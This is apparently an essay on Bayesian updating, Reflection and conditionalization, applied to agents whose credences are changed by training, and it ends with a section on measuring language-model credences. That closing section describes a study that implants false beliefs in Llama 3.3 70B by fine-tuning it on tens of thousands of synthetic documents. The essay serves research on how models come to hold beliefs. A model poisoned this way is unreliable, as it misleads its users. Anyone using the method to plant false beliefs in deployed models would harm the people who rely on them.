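Training may also change an agent's credences without giving it any proposition to conditionalize on. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to agents that follow Jeffrey's rule. As Skyrms explains the idea, an agent with no words for how a cloth will look by candlelight can still describe the credences it might have after seeing the cloth.

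Suppose the agent expects a glimpse of the cloth to move its credence that the cloth is green from 0.4 to 0.8 with probability 1/3, and otherwise to 0.2. Its credence that the cloth came from the workshop would then move from 0.3 to 0.5 or 0.2, respectively. If it trusts these later credences as Reflection requires, it can treat "my credence in green is now 0.8" as the evidence, and Good's proof still works. If someone will offer it a $0.35 ticket that pays $1 if the cloth came from the workshop, it will buy the ticket only if its credence in the workshop rises to 0.5. Its expected profit would then be $0.15, so the glimpse is worth a third of that, or $0.05.

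Skyrms then drops Jeffrey's rule as well. The agent may be about to think hard about something, or to have an experience it can't describe. Skyrms assumes only that its present credences satisfy a general form of Reflection for the coming change.

His argument depends on the shape of the graph of the expected value of the agent's best option against its credence in X. For the $0.50 ticket, the graph is flat at zero up to a credence of 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Each act has its own straight line, and the agent always takes the highest, so the graph can only bend upwards. On such a graph, the average height at two points is never less than the height midway between them, and the same is true of weighted averages. So if the agent's later credences average to its present one, the average value of its best option can't fall.

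This is only half of what the argument needs, as random training shows. Its later credences, 0.7 and 0.1, average out to 0.3. After training, the agent will on average expect to make about $0.067 from the $0.50 ticket, the same as with informative training. But by its present credences, a ticket it buys when its later credence is 0.7 still has only a 0.3 chance of paying, so today it expects to lose about $0.067. Reflection supplies the other half, because it guarantees that the agent already agrees with its later self about how good that self's choices will be.

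Huttegger (2017), in *Reflection*, a chapter of his book on rational learning, argues in the other direction, deriving Reflection from the requirement that learning should never be expected to make decisions worse. The $0.80 ticket in Brown's argument shows why. After slanted training and a good report, the agent would buy the ticket at an expected loss of ten cents. Whenever a later credence differs from the agent's present credence in X given that later credence, some price lies between the two, and a ticket at that price would lead to a similar loss. The training's benefits in other cases may hide the loss, but a ticket that is void in those cases would reveal it.

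A change in credences counts as learning if the agent doesn't expect it to worsen any decision the agent may face. This definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the process that produces the change. Maher had proposed a similar definition, on which an agent regards a change as a learning experience exactly when the change satisfies Reflection. That definition covers more than gaining evidence, since someone may learn the square root of 289 just by thinking about it.

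Maher's account also covers changes that are only partly learning. It defines what the agent thinks it would learn as the difference between its present credences and its present credences conditional on the change. By this measure, slanted training teaches the agent the same thing as the report, and the rest of the change is distortion. After a bad report, the learning lowers the agent's credence in X, but the distortion raises it by more, so the agent ends up more confident of X than it was before.

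### Two prices and many prices

Slanted training is not a learning experience by either definition. It could still be worth having, since an agent usually faces only some decisions. The table gives the expected gain or loss from each training if someone later offers the agent a ticket on X at one of two prices. An agent without training would decline at both prices. The last column gives the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

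| Training | Ticket at $0.50 | Ticket at $0.35 | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Informative | +0.067 | +0.117 | 0.13 |
| Slanted | +0.067 | −0.05 | about 0.203 |
| Random | −0.067 | −0.017 | 0.29 |
| Fixed | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.57 |

At a price of $0.50, slanted training is as good as informative training. The agent will be too confident after either report, but its credence will still be above 0.5 after a good report and below 0.5 after a bad one, so it will make the same choices as it would after informative training. At $0.35, its credence of 0.4 after a bad report is enough to make it buy. It will then buy whichever report it reads, so it loses the benefit of reading the report and is worse off than with no training.

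Slanted training is worth as much as informative training if the ticket costs between $0.40 and $0.70. It does harm at prices between $0.30 and $0.40, where the agent buys after a bad report, and between $0.70 and $0.90, where it overpays after a good one. At any other price, the agent does as well as it would with no training.

An agent that doesn't know which ticket price to expect can use the Brier score to judge a training, because if every price from nothing to a dollar is equally likely, its expected gain is exactly half the expected improvement in its score. For slanted training, the gain is a third of a cent. The score is a poor guide for an agent that expects most tickets to cost about $0.35.

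Slanted training is only slightly better than no training. Learning from the report would improve the agent's expected score by 0.08, but the distortion cancels about 0.073 of that improvement. If a bad report left the agent's credence at 0.42 instead of 0.4, the distortion would worsen the expected score by about 0.082, and the agent would do better to learn nothing. In the example as it stands, slanted training violates Reflection but is still worth accepting if the only alternative is no training.

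Fixed training has no such advantage, because the agent learns nothing about X from it. Skyrms puts the reason this way: "If you know where you're going, you're already there." An agent whose credence is still 0.3 must therefore think the training will mislead it. It doesn't expect to gain from the training at any ticket price, although at some prices the training wouldn't affect its choice.

### What Maher's principle forbids

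Comparisons like these lie behind Maher's claim that the irrationality is often in bringing about a violation of Reflection, not in expecting one.

In his main example, a bookmaker offers someone a bet on a coin toss that wins $1 if they are right and loses $2 if they are wrong. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, they should decline. A free drug would make them certain of heads or certain of tails, with equal probability. After taking it they would bet, with an even chance of winning by their present credences, so they expect to lose $0.50 by taking the drug.

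Maher proves a general principle. Compare an option that may lead to a violation of Reflection with an alternative. The alternative has at least as high an expected utility if the agent knows that these conditions hold:

- Any change of credence that follows the alternative would satisfy Reflection.
- The two options affect the agent's interests only through the choices it would go on to make. Neither carries a reward or a penalty of its own, and neither changes what the agent will be able to choose later.
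- Whatever the agent would learn about the relevant facts from the distorting option, it would also learn from the alternative.
- Neither option has any causal influence on those facts.
- Neither option is evidence for things that it has no tendency to cause.

In the proof, both options give the agent the information it needs for its later choices. After the alternative, it will make the choices that this information supports by its present standards. After the distortion, it will choose by different credences, so its choices can be as good by those standards but no better.

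If the choice is between informative and slanted training, all five conditions hold, so the agent can never expect to do better with slanted training. They also hold if the choice is between no training and random or fixed training, so the agent can never expect to gain from random or fixed training. But if the choice is between slanted training and no training, the third condition fails, since only slanted training lets the agent benefit from the report.

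Maher's own example of this failure is Persi the magician. Anyone who talks to Persi will become certain of whatever he says, even though the listener now thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he is wrong. On the bookmaker's terms, talking to him has an expected return of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or $0.70, and not talking to him returns nothing, so the listener should talk to him and accept becoming overconfident.

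The second condition fails if an agent is rewarded for having particular credences. Maher imagines a superior being who gives eternal bliss to everyone who is certain that pigs can fly. An agent who foresaw taking a drug that produced this certainty would violate Reflection about as badly as possible, but the drug would obviously be worth taking.

The last condition excludes cases like Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box alone, or both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms supposes that the predictor also offers a free look inside the opaque box. An evidential decision theorist would refuse, because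 they know that whatever they saw, they would then take both boxes, which would be a sign that the opaque one was empty. Good's theorem therefore fails for evidential decision theory, but Skyrms shows that it holds for causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it might bring about.

Maher concludes from the examples of Persi and the pigs that violating conditionalization can be rational. But the calculations show only that the listener should talk to Persi, not that certainty is the right response to what he says. If losing the bet cost $20 instead of $2, a listener with a credence of 0.9 would decline it, while one who was certain would accept it, with an expected loss of $1.10. A defender of planning to conditionalize can therefore accept Maher's principle and still regard the overconfidence as a flaw, outweighed at the smaller stakes by the benefit of talking to Persi.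 Similarly, an agent may welcome slanted training and still think that 0.9 is the wrong response to a good report.

An agent that was assigned its training hasn't broken the principle, but it can still use the comparison to work out which training it has reason to prefer.

### Credences that affect the truth

Suppose that, unlike in the cases so far, the agent's credence in X can affect whether X is true. Let X be the proposition that a job interview will go well, where confidence helps. The chance of a good interview is 0.3 if the candidate's credence in X is below 0.5, and 0.9 otherwise. If something fixes the candidate's credence at 0.9, it will match the chance. The change satisfies Reflection, and the expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.09.

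A candidate who foresees this change should already have a credence of 0.9, because the interview depends on the credence they will have by then. A credence of 0.3 was right only assuming nothing would change it. In the original example, by contrast, knowing about the fixed training gave the agent no reason to revise its opinion of X.

Accuracy is a bad guide to whether such a change is worth accepting. Suppose X is the proposition that the candidate will fall ill, and that worrying about illness brings it on with the same probabilities as before. The Brier scores are also the same, but no sensible person would accept the change for the sake of a more accurate belief. The choice should depend on how much the candidate wants X to be true. Maher considers a case in which a drug makes someone sure how a coin will land and a benevolent genie then makes it land that way. He counts taking the drug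 as learning the outcome, which fits his definition of learning but stretches the word's ordinary meaning.

In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber studies these cases in general. A mind reader observes an agent's credence c in a proposition and sets the chance of that proposition to f(c), where the agent knows the function f. If the agent also knows its own credence, that credence must be a fixed point, meaning that f(c) = c, because otherwise the agent would believe that the chance differs from its credence.

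The interview has two fixed points, 0.3 and 0.9, and the evidence doesn't favour either. If confidence made the candidate careless, so that the chance of success was 0.9 below a credence of 0.5 and 0.3 otherwise, there would be no fixed point, and the candidate would have to regard any credence they held as mistaken. Herbert Simon pointed out in 1954 that there is always a fixed point if the chance varies with credence without sudden jumps. For example, if the chance falls with confidence as 0.9 − 0.6c, where c is the candidate's credence, the fixed point is about 0.56.

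An example adapted from Reaber shows that the smooth version creates a problem for conditionalization. Suppose the candidate may learn that the interview works this way, and is almost certain that the news would frighten them into a credence of 0. At that credence, the chance of a good interview is 0.9, so their present credence in X, given that they get the news, is close to 0.9. But if they got the news and conditionalized, their credence would move to about 0.9, and the chance would then be only about 0.36. The rational response is a credence of about 0.56.

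The candidate's conditional credence was correct only given a forecast that conditionalizing would make false. One could object that the candidate would learn more than "I got the news", and that their full evidence has to include how they react to it. Reaber replies that the rule would then need its own result as an input, so no one could use it to work out how to update. He allows that rational updating may have to be representable as conditionalization afterwards. His position seems right, and it limits the claim that an agent's forecast of its credences is irrelevant to its plan. That claim is plausible for a thermometer reading or a test report, but not for an interview whose outcome depends on what the candidate thinks.

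Beliefs can also affect things other than their own truth. In another of Reaber's cases, a mind reader vows to kill the agent if its credence in some proposition comes close to 0 or 1, and then offers to tell it whether the proposition is true. The agent should obviously decline. To save Good's theorem, one would have to deny that the information is free, but Reaber finds it unclear how to define "free" to exclude this case without making the theorem trivial.

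### Training that changes values

All of these comparisons assume that the agent will want the same things after training. Suppose that informative training also gives the agent a taste for gambling, so that owning a ticket is worth an extra $0.45 to it. At a price of $0.50, it will then buy a ticket even after a bad report, when it values the ticket at $0.55 but expects a payout of only $0.10. It will also buy after a good report. By its present values, the agent expects to lose $0.20. Its later credences are fine and satisfy Reflection, but Good's theorem fails because the later choices serve different preferences.

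Some changes of value are more like learning. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and see only two options, splitting it or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice that they could split it in different ways. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni call this "value refinement". The agent divides a coarse option into finer ones and discovers how much it values each.

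They require refinement to satisfy a principle modelled on Reflection. Suppose an agent will divide an act into two versions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values it will give them after reflection, and let q be the probability it will then give to the first version on the supposition that it performs the act. The refinement reflection principle is

present value of the act = expected value of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂.

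An agent that satisfies this principle doesn't expect reflection to make the act as a whole look better or worse. London and Mohseni prove that if the act is currently the agent's best option, and the agent thinks the two versions might differ in value, it should expect to gain by refining before it chooses. The proof resembles Good's. Suppose the arborist values splitting the orange at 5, and expects to find that one half is worth 8 to them and the other 2. If they don't specify a half, they are equally likely to get either, so the average is still 5. After reflection, they can ask for the half worth 8. If reflection uses time or other resources, and each further step is worth less than the one before, the agent should stop when the next step would be worth less than the resources it uses.

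The principle rules out the taste for gambling, because the agent values the ticket at $0.30 today and expects to value it at $0.75 later. But it constrains only the average of the agent's possible later values, so it has the same weakness that random training exposed for credences. Suppose the arborist hasn't yet thought about seeds or rind, and a lottery will give them a strong desire for one or the other. The expected value of splitting the orange is still 5, and they can expect to get 8 by their later values. Yet someone who cares about propagating rare trees gains nothing if the lottery leaves them wanting rind.

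London and Mohseni exclude such cases by restricting their results to changes that specify more precisely what the agent is already committed to, which leaves out experiences that transform a person's preferences. So when training changes an agent's values, the agent needs to know whether the new values make its old commitments more precise or replace them, and it can't determine this from the averages.

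When a change replaces the agent's values, it is also less clear that the agent should judge the change by its present standards. With credences, the earlier and later selves are both trying to be right about X, and the earlier self can have good evidence that the later one will be wrong. In the gambler's case, the agent expects to lose $0.20 by its present values and gain $0.25 by its later ones, but the two selves need not disagree about any fact. An agent deciding now can only use its present values. But people often agree to things that will change their tastes, such as moving to another country or having a child, and an expected loss by their old tastes hardly shows that they are making a mistake.

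## What to believe when one cannot tell what moved one's credences

After training, an agent can no longer choose whether to accept the change, but it must decide whether to keep its new credence. Deciding is easy if the agent remembers having slanted training, because it can correct for the slant. It is harder if the same credence could have come from either evidence or interference.

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two trainings an agent gets. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets informative training, which leaves its credence in X at 0.7 or 0.1 depending on the report. If the coin lands tails, the trainers set the agent's credence in X to 0.7 whatever the report says. The agent knows this set-up both before and after training. Afterwards it finds that its credence in X is 0.7, but it doesn't know how the coin landed or what the report said.

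We can divide the possibilities into sixty equally likely cases, thirty for each training.

| Training | Ends at 0.7 | Ends at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 10 cases, X true in 7 | 20 cases, X true in 2 |
| Set to 0.7 | 30 cases, X true in 9 | None |

The agent ends at 0.7 in forty cases, and X is true in sixteen of them. Its credence in X should therefore be 0.4.

An agent that ends at 0.7 should adopt a credence of 0.4. Ending at 0.7 is evidence about how the coin landed, because the agent always ends there if its trainers set its credence, but only a third of the time if they inform it. The probability that its training was informative therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The agent should give a weight of 1/4 to the 0.7 that informative training would justify and 3/4 to its prior of 0.3, which yields 0.4. Weighting them equally would yield 0.5, but would ignore the evidence about the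 coin. If the agent had ended at 0.1, it would have known that its training was informative and could have kept that credence.

### The credence as a reading

Telling an agent to have credence 0.4 because it finds that its credence is 0.7 makes sense only if the two numbers describe different things. The 0.7 is the credence that training produced, and the agent should treat it like a reading from an instrument that is sometimes stuck. The 0.4 is the agent's credence after taking that reading into account. Van Fraassen's chilblain sufferers likewise treat their urge to predict rain as a reading.

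The reading must stay the same while the agent thinks. If the agent moved to 0.4 and then asked how likely X is given that training left it at 0.4, it would get no answer, because neither training would leave it at 0.4. The agent must also be able to depart from its first inclination, which it could not do if training had permanently fixed its credence.

### Two roads to Shangri-La

The best-known case of this kind comes from *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (Arntzenius 2003). The law of Shangri-La admits travellers only if, once inside, they no longer know which path they took. The guardians toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the traveller goes by the mountains, and the guardians leave the traveller's memories alone. If it lands tails, the traveller goes by the sea, and on arrival the guardians replace the memories of the sea with ones of the mountains. The traveller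 knows all this from the start.

Suppose the coin lands heads. On the road, the traveller sees mountains and is certain of heads. Once inside, they still remember the mountains, and nobody has altered their memory. But they would have had the same memory if the coin had landed tails, so Arntzenius concludes that their credence in heads should fall from 1 to 1/2.

The traveller's experience is weaker evidence about the coin in Shangri-La than it was on the road. Seeing mountains on the road rules out tails, because a traveller on the other path would be looking at the sea, but remembering mountains in Shangri-La doesn't, because the traveller would have that memory after either path. The traveller hasn't learned anything surprising, since they knew they would arrive with memories of mountains, and they haven't forgotten anything either, unlike the man in Talbott's spaghetti example.

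The calculation is the same as for the two trainings, with the memory taking the place of the reading. Arntzenius notes that it extends to cases where devices on both roads replace memories only some of the time. If one in ten mountain travellers gets sea memories and half of the sea travellers get mountain memories, then someone who remembers mountains should have a credence in heads of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64.

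Conditionalization can't produce either result from the traveller's credences on the road, because conditionalizing on new evidence can't lower a credence of 1. Reflection is also wrong here, since it would require a traveller who knows they will later have credence 1/2 in heads to have that credence now, even while looking at the mountains.

Van Fraassen suggested to Arntzenius that the traveller's opinion should instead become completely vague on arrival. Arntzenius replies with a case in which two travellers share a car and only one looks out of the window. The memory device does not affect the one who doesn't look, whose credence in heads is 1/2 throughout. Once they arrive, neither has better information about the coin than the other, so it would be odd if the one who looked had to end up with a vaguer opinion just for having looked.

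The LessWrong post *person moments make sense of anthropics* argues that conditionalization is enough for such cases. It treats the beliefs of one's past self as just another source of information, and forced memory loss as a fact about how reliable that source is. The traveller can then start from credences that favour neither path and conditionalize on all the information available now, which gives 1/2. This keeps the conditionalization formula but drops the requirement to start from yesterday's credences, much as Hedden's view does.

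### Staying certain of the mountains

Schwarz disagrees with Arntzenius about the traveller. In *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, he asks whether a belief should fit only the evidence one has now or earlier evidence too. He thinks someone who did come by the mountains should remain confident of it. This fits his view that people shouldn't revise their beliefs in response to expected news.

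In Schwarz's *Shangri La Variations*, the traveller can choose in advance how their beliefs will change at the gate and wants them to be as accurate as possible. Before the coin toss, a plan to be certain of the mountains has an expected Brier score of 0.5, because it has a 50% chance of being completely wrong. A plan to have credence 1/2 scores 0.25. As Schwarz says, equal credence is the best plan if the new belief can't depend on the old one. But a traveller who is already on the mountain path and certain of it expects a score of 0 from staying certain and 0.25 from moving to 1/2. So which plan maximizes expected accuracy depends on when the traveller makes it.

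Schwarz considers the sea traveller in *What if I went by the Sea?*. What this traveller should believe depends on what the guardians replace. They might replace only the traveller's evidence about the journey, or also implant a belief that the traveller came by the mountains. If they do both, someone who keeps the belief they arrive with will be certain of having come by the mountains, whichever route the traveller took.

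Training is more like this second possibility, because it acts directly on the agent's credences. An agent that keeps its credence at 0.7 will do well if its training was informative, but it can't tell whether the training was informative. Over the forty cases in which it ends at 0.7, it expects a Brier score of 0.33 from keeping 0.7 and 0.24 from moving to 0.4, where lower is better. Schwarz's verdict is plausible for someone whose belief nobody has tampered with. It is less useful as advice, because a traveller with an implanted belief would also think they were following it.

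### Conditionalizing on having learned something

The standard arguments for planning to conditionalize assume that the agent's possible evidence forms a partition and that the agent can recognize which member it has learned. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) considers Greaves and Wallace's argument without this assumption. She shows that it works for an agent that is certain that, for each proposition it might learn, it will learn that proposition if and only if it is true.

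Ordinary evidence often isn't like this. In Schoenfield's example, someone about to turn on the radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore. But it could be raining there without their learning it, perhaps because they hear only static.

Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 that it is raining in Singapore. If it is raining, there is a 0.8 chance that they will hear about it. Otherwise they will hear static. If they hear static and conditionalize on what they have learned about Singapore, which is nothing, they will stay at 1/2. But static is more likely if it is dry. The joint probability of static and rain is 0.1, and that of static and no rain is 0.5, so their credence in rain, given that they learn nothing, is 1/6. After static, moving to 1/6 has an expected Brier score of about 0.14, compared with 0.25 for staying at 1/2 (lower is better).

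Schoenfield proves that, in general, an agent that learns E maximizes expected accuracy by conditionalizing on the proposition that it has learned E, rather than on E itself. The things an agent might learn don't always form a partition, but the propositions about which of them it has learned always do, because it will learn exactly one thing in total (possibly nothing). Greaves and Wallace's theorem therefore applies to this second set. If the agent is certain that it will learn E exactly when E is true, both ways of updating give the same result.

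Schoenfield extends this result to Jeffrey's cases, in which experience doesn't make the agent certain of anything. The most accurate response in these cases is to conditionalize on the fact that one's credences have shifted in a certain way, not to follow Jeffrey's rule. The agent with two possible trainings arrived at 0.4 in this way, by conditionalizing on the fact that training had left it at 0.7.

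The rule is demanding, because an agent that follows it will always be certain of what it has learned, or of what shift it has undergone. Aaron Bronfman had objected to a similar rule, arguing that we should compare only procedures the agent can competently carry out. Someone who sometimes learns things without realizing it can't carry out this one.

Schoenfield replies that it is hard to say which procedures count. Suppose a parent reasonably expects that they won't be able to help being certain that their child is the best player on the team. When the time comes, they can judge the evidence well after all, and it suggests that the child is mediocre. If the right procedure depended on what the parent had expected to be able to do, they would now have to be certain that the child was the best. For the same reason, an agent that forecast a distortion that never happened shouldn't have to believe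 as if the distortion had happened.

### When a conditionalizer can lose

Dutch books depend on the partition assumption too. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, imagines an experiment with a hidden object that is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Suppose each has probability 1/3. A participant will learn either the object's colour or its shape. First, a truthful friend tells them one of these three things:

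- They will learn that it is green or learn that it is blue.
- They will learn that it is a cube or learn that it is a sphere.
- They will learn that it is green or learn that it is a sphere.

In the first two situations, the possible evidence forms a partition, and the participant avoids a Dutch book by conditionalizing. Learning "green" or learning "sphere" then raises their credence in a green sphere to 1/2. In the last situation, the evidence overlaps, as in the example with three doors, and conditionalizing raises their credence in a green sphere to 1/2 whatever they learn. A bookmaker can buy a one-dollar ticket on a green sphere from them today for $0.33 and sell it back afterwards for $0.50.

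Satisfying Reflection today doesn't help. Gallow describes a puzzle from Matthias Hild in which an agent moves its present credence to 1/2 because it foresees ending up there. But if it then conditionalizes, it will end up at 2/3. If it moves to 2/3 today, it will end up at 4/5, and so on.

Gallow concludes that two common ideas conflict. One is that the right response to evidence depends only on the evidence and one's prior. The other is that a rational way of updating can't expose anyone to a Dutch book. If both were true, the participant would have to respond to "green" in the same way in the first and last situations and still avoid the loss. Gallow therefore thinks that these Dutch books can't justify conditionalization as philosophers usually understand it. A similar Dutch book works against agents that follow Jeffrey's rule, if every shift they might undergo raises their credence in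 one of two overlapping propositions.

The agent's trainings are a reason to give up the first idea, at least when the evidence is the agent's own state, because the right response to that evidence depends on what else could have happened. If the agent finds itself at 0.7, that supports a credence of 0.7 if the training was certain to be informative, 0.3 if the trainers were certain to set its credence, and 0.4 if a coin toss decided between the two.

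Schoenfield's rule allows for this. If someone with a green sphere in front of them is equally likely to learn either fact, conditionalizing on having learned "green" leaves their credence in a green sphere at 1/3, and the bookmaker can't profit. Gallow objects that someone who is entitled to conditionalize on having learned "green" must have learned more than "green", so we described their evidence wrongly. Schoenfield replies that an ideal reasoner works out that they have learned "green" while processing the evidence, just as they work out its other consequences, so the experience itself needn't have provided this information.

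### Evidence one can't recognize

Zendejas Medina defends ordinary conditionalization for people who can't always tell what their evidence is. In one of his examples, someone about to open their eyes may see a hand, have an experience just like seeing one because a demon is deceiving them, or have no such experience. Some philosophers think a person who really sees the hand learns that they have a hand, while a deceived person learns only that they seem to see one.

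Suppose the three possibilities have probabilities 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5. A deceived person who conditionalizes on seeming to see a hand will have credence 0.9 that they have one. Schoenfield's rule instead tells them to conditionalize on having learned only that they seem to see a hand. On this description of the evidence, that happens only when there is a demon, so they should be certain they are being deceived. This is hardly reasonable for someone who notices nothing wrong. (Someone who thinks the experience provides the same evidence in both cases can follow Schoenfield's rule and still arrive at 0.9.)

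Zendejas Medina argues that the problem lies in the step from making a good plan to carrying it out. The most accurate plan is to believe every truth and no falsehoods, but nobody has a duty to carry it out, because people don't know what it would require them to believe. On his account, one must carry out a plan for a given condition only if one has learned that the condition holds. The deceived person has learned that they seem to see a hand, but not that this is all they have learned. They should therefore have the credence they earlier thought best for cases in which they seem to see a hand, which is 0.9. He uses this idea to build two new arguments for conditionalization, one about accuracy and one about practical plans.

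This defence applies to the two trainings if we change what the agent remembers. Suppose informative training lets the agent read the report, while the other training gives it an equally vivid false impression of having read a good one. On this view of evidence, an agent that read a good report has learned that the report was good and should have credence 0.7. An agent with the false impression has learned only that it seems to have read a good report, which supports 0.4. So two agents that can't tell their situations apart should have different credences. This may correctly describe what their evidence supports, but neither agent can use it to decide between 0.7 and 0.4.

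### Certain of something false

Rescorla's improved Dutch book argument supports conditionalizing even when training has made an agent certain of something false. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, explain that this matters because a sensible agent knows that it is sometimes certain of falsehoods. An argument that counted only the possibilities the agent hasn't yet ruled out would show only that the agent will *think* conditionalizing is best.

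Pettigrew has an accuracy argument that doesn't assume the agent is right about its evidence either. It supports van Fraassen's averaging requirement, from which conditionalization follows. Slanted training violates that requirement, so some other combination of credences is more accurate in every case. In one example, the prior is 0.35 and the later credences are 0.85 and 0.35. The table sums the Brier scores for the credences in X before and after training.

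| Outcome | 0.3, then 0.9 or 0.4 | 0.35, then 0.85 or 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher credence, X true | 0.50 | 0.445 |
| Higher credence, X false | 0.90 | 0.845 |
| Lower credence, X true | 0.85 | 0.845 |
| Lower credence, X false | 0.25 | 0.245 |

The comparison never mentions the report, so it doesn't matter whether the agent is right about it.

These arguments take the agent's certainty as given and apply only to the credences that go with it. Rescorla's norm, for example, does this when the certainty comes from a bump on the head. Staffel and De Bona extend the approach to agents that become certain of logical falsehoods, including obvious ones, and ask whether this extension goes too far.

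An agent that distrusts its training also needs to know whether to trust its certainty about its evidence. The agent described earlier mistakes one bad report in ten for a good one. If it becomes certain that the report was good and conditionalizes on the report's being good, its credence in X will be 0.7. If it instead follows Schoenfield's rule and conditionalizes on *having become certain* that the report was good, its credence in X will be 0.6, and its credence that the report was good will be 5/6. By its earlier credences, 0.6 is expected to be slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.24 compared with 0.25.

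The two answers are compatible. A credence of 0.7 fits an agent that is certain the report was good, while 0.6 fits one that treats its certainty as evidence that could be misleading. But once the agent is certain about the report, conditionalizing on new evidence can never make it less certain. To become less certain, it has to go back to its earlier credences and conditionalize on the fact that training made it certain.

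### What a correction needs

To get from 0.7 to 0.4, the agent needs a record of its prior and the set-up, and a map of the credence each training would have produced after each report. An error in any of these leads to a different answer. The table assumes that the agent finds itself at 0.7 and that the rest of its information is correct.

| The agent's records | Corrected credence in X |
|---|---|
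| All correct | 0.4 |
| Prior was 0.7, not 0.3 | About 0.78 |
| Chance of informative training was 0.9, not 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The other training would have set it to 0.9, not 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the agent mistakes its new credence of 0.7 for its prior. It then treats ending at 0.7 as further evidence for X, and so counts the same change twice. In the last row, the agent wrongly concludes that its training must have been informative and makes no correction.

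Training might alter these records too. If the agent knows how likely this is, it can treat the records as further readings. Suppose it seems to remember being told that its training was informative. Informative training always leaves a true memory of this, and the other training may leave a false one. If the other training never leaves the false memory, the agent can trust what it remembers and stay at 0.7. If it leaves one half the time, the agent's credence should be 0.46. If it always leaves one, the memory is as useless as that of the traveller in Shangri-La who remembers the mountains, and the agent's credence should return to 0.4.

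But the agent still needs to know how often the other training leaves a false memory, and training could have altered that information too. More records won't remove this problem, since the agent has to rely on something it hasn't checked. Formal defences of Reflection usually assume that people have perfect access to their own beliefs, and Bronfman argues for a weaker assumption of self-trust. An agent that corrects its credences also needs some self-trust, at least in its present memory and reasoning.

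If the agent doesn't know that training may have altered its records, it has no reason to allow for this. Gallow discusses someone whose memory has been tampered with, who has no evidence of the tampering and can't rule out that everything is normal. Similarly, an agent whose records have been altered to show that its training was certain to be informative will reason correctly from false information and keep its credence of 0.7.

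Sometimes the alterations will be inconsistent. If training changed only the agent's record of its prior, from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent might notice that a good report from a test this reliable should have raised its credence to about 0.93, and wonder why its credence is only 0.7. More thorough training would leave no such inconsistency for the agent to notice.

The agent would then need a record that training can't change, such as a written log of its prior, the set-up and the map. The log helps only if the agent still trusts it, and training could change that too. An agent convinced that the log is a forgery could read the correct figures and still keep its credence of 0.7.

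## What training does to the credences of language models

Developers change what a language model believes by training it further, and the model cannot choose the text they use. As in the running example, we can ask whether such training is informative, slanted or fixed. To answer that, we need a way to measure the model's credences.

### Reading a credence off a model

Hofweber and colleagues define credence by how a model would continue the question "Is it the case that X?" They add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing ("yes", "sure", "indeed") and of all the ways of disagreeing, and set

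credence in X = agreement / (agreement + disagreement).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.27 to agreeing with X, 0.63 to disagreeing, and the remaining 0.10 to replies such as "As an AI, I can't discuss that." Its credence in X is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), or 0.3.

Hofweber and colleagues don't count phrases like "I am quite sure that X" towards a model's credence in X, because doing so would spoil any check of whether the model says it is sure only when its credence is high. They also don't require the credences in X and not-X to add up to 1. If they don't add up, the fault is in the model, not the measure. The definition covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

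A more basic problem is that these are probabilities of words. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how they can differ from credences even in a perfect predictor of text. Suppose half the writers in a body of text assert X, and 80 percent of what they write is formal. The other half deny X, and 80 percent of what they write is informal. The predictor should give "yes" a probability of 0.8 when a question about X is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. A bookmaker could sell it a one-dollar ticket on X for $0.80 in formal language, buy the ticket back for $0.20 in informal language, and keep $0.60 whether or not X is true.

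This is correct as a prediction of text, because the style is evidence about who is writing. But people who ask a model a question choose the style themselves, and their choice has nothing to do with X. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because training to predict text doesn't involve comparing the answers to two versions of a question.

Dragonevskiy also tested small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their credences were close to coherent within a single question format, but a bettor could still guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by combining bets across formats or on a claim and its negation. Training the models against an adversary that looked for such bets removed most of the incoherence, but in the first version of this training, half the runs ended with uninformative credences. After a correction, the largest model was almost perfectly coherent but also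 almost certain of most of its answers, so its coherence may have been partly due to overconfidence.

The main alternative is a probe, which reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Researchers show the model many statements they know to be true or false, and find a direction in its internal activity that separates the two groups. The position of a new statement along this direction gives a number between 0 and 1. A probe might detect when a model's answers differ from what it represents internally. But a probe that sorts statements well doesn't necessarily produce fair betting prices. A reading of 0.9 means that the statement resembles the true ones in the sample, but it doesn't guarantee that nine in ten statements with that reading are true.

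A language model may not have a single credence in a given claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* suggests that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. It therefore makes sense to test a belief in several ways, as the main experiment on implanted beliefs does.

### Implanting a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe 24 false claims. Some were merely conceivable, such as a golfer turning down a rival league in 2022. Others were plausible-sounding technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. A few were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

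Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it is true and had a language model produce 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried putting the claim in the model's instructions and editing the model's internal components directly.

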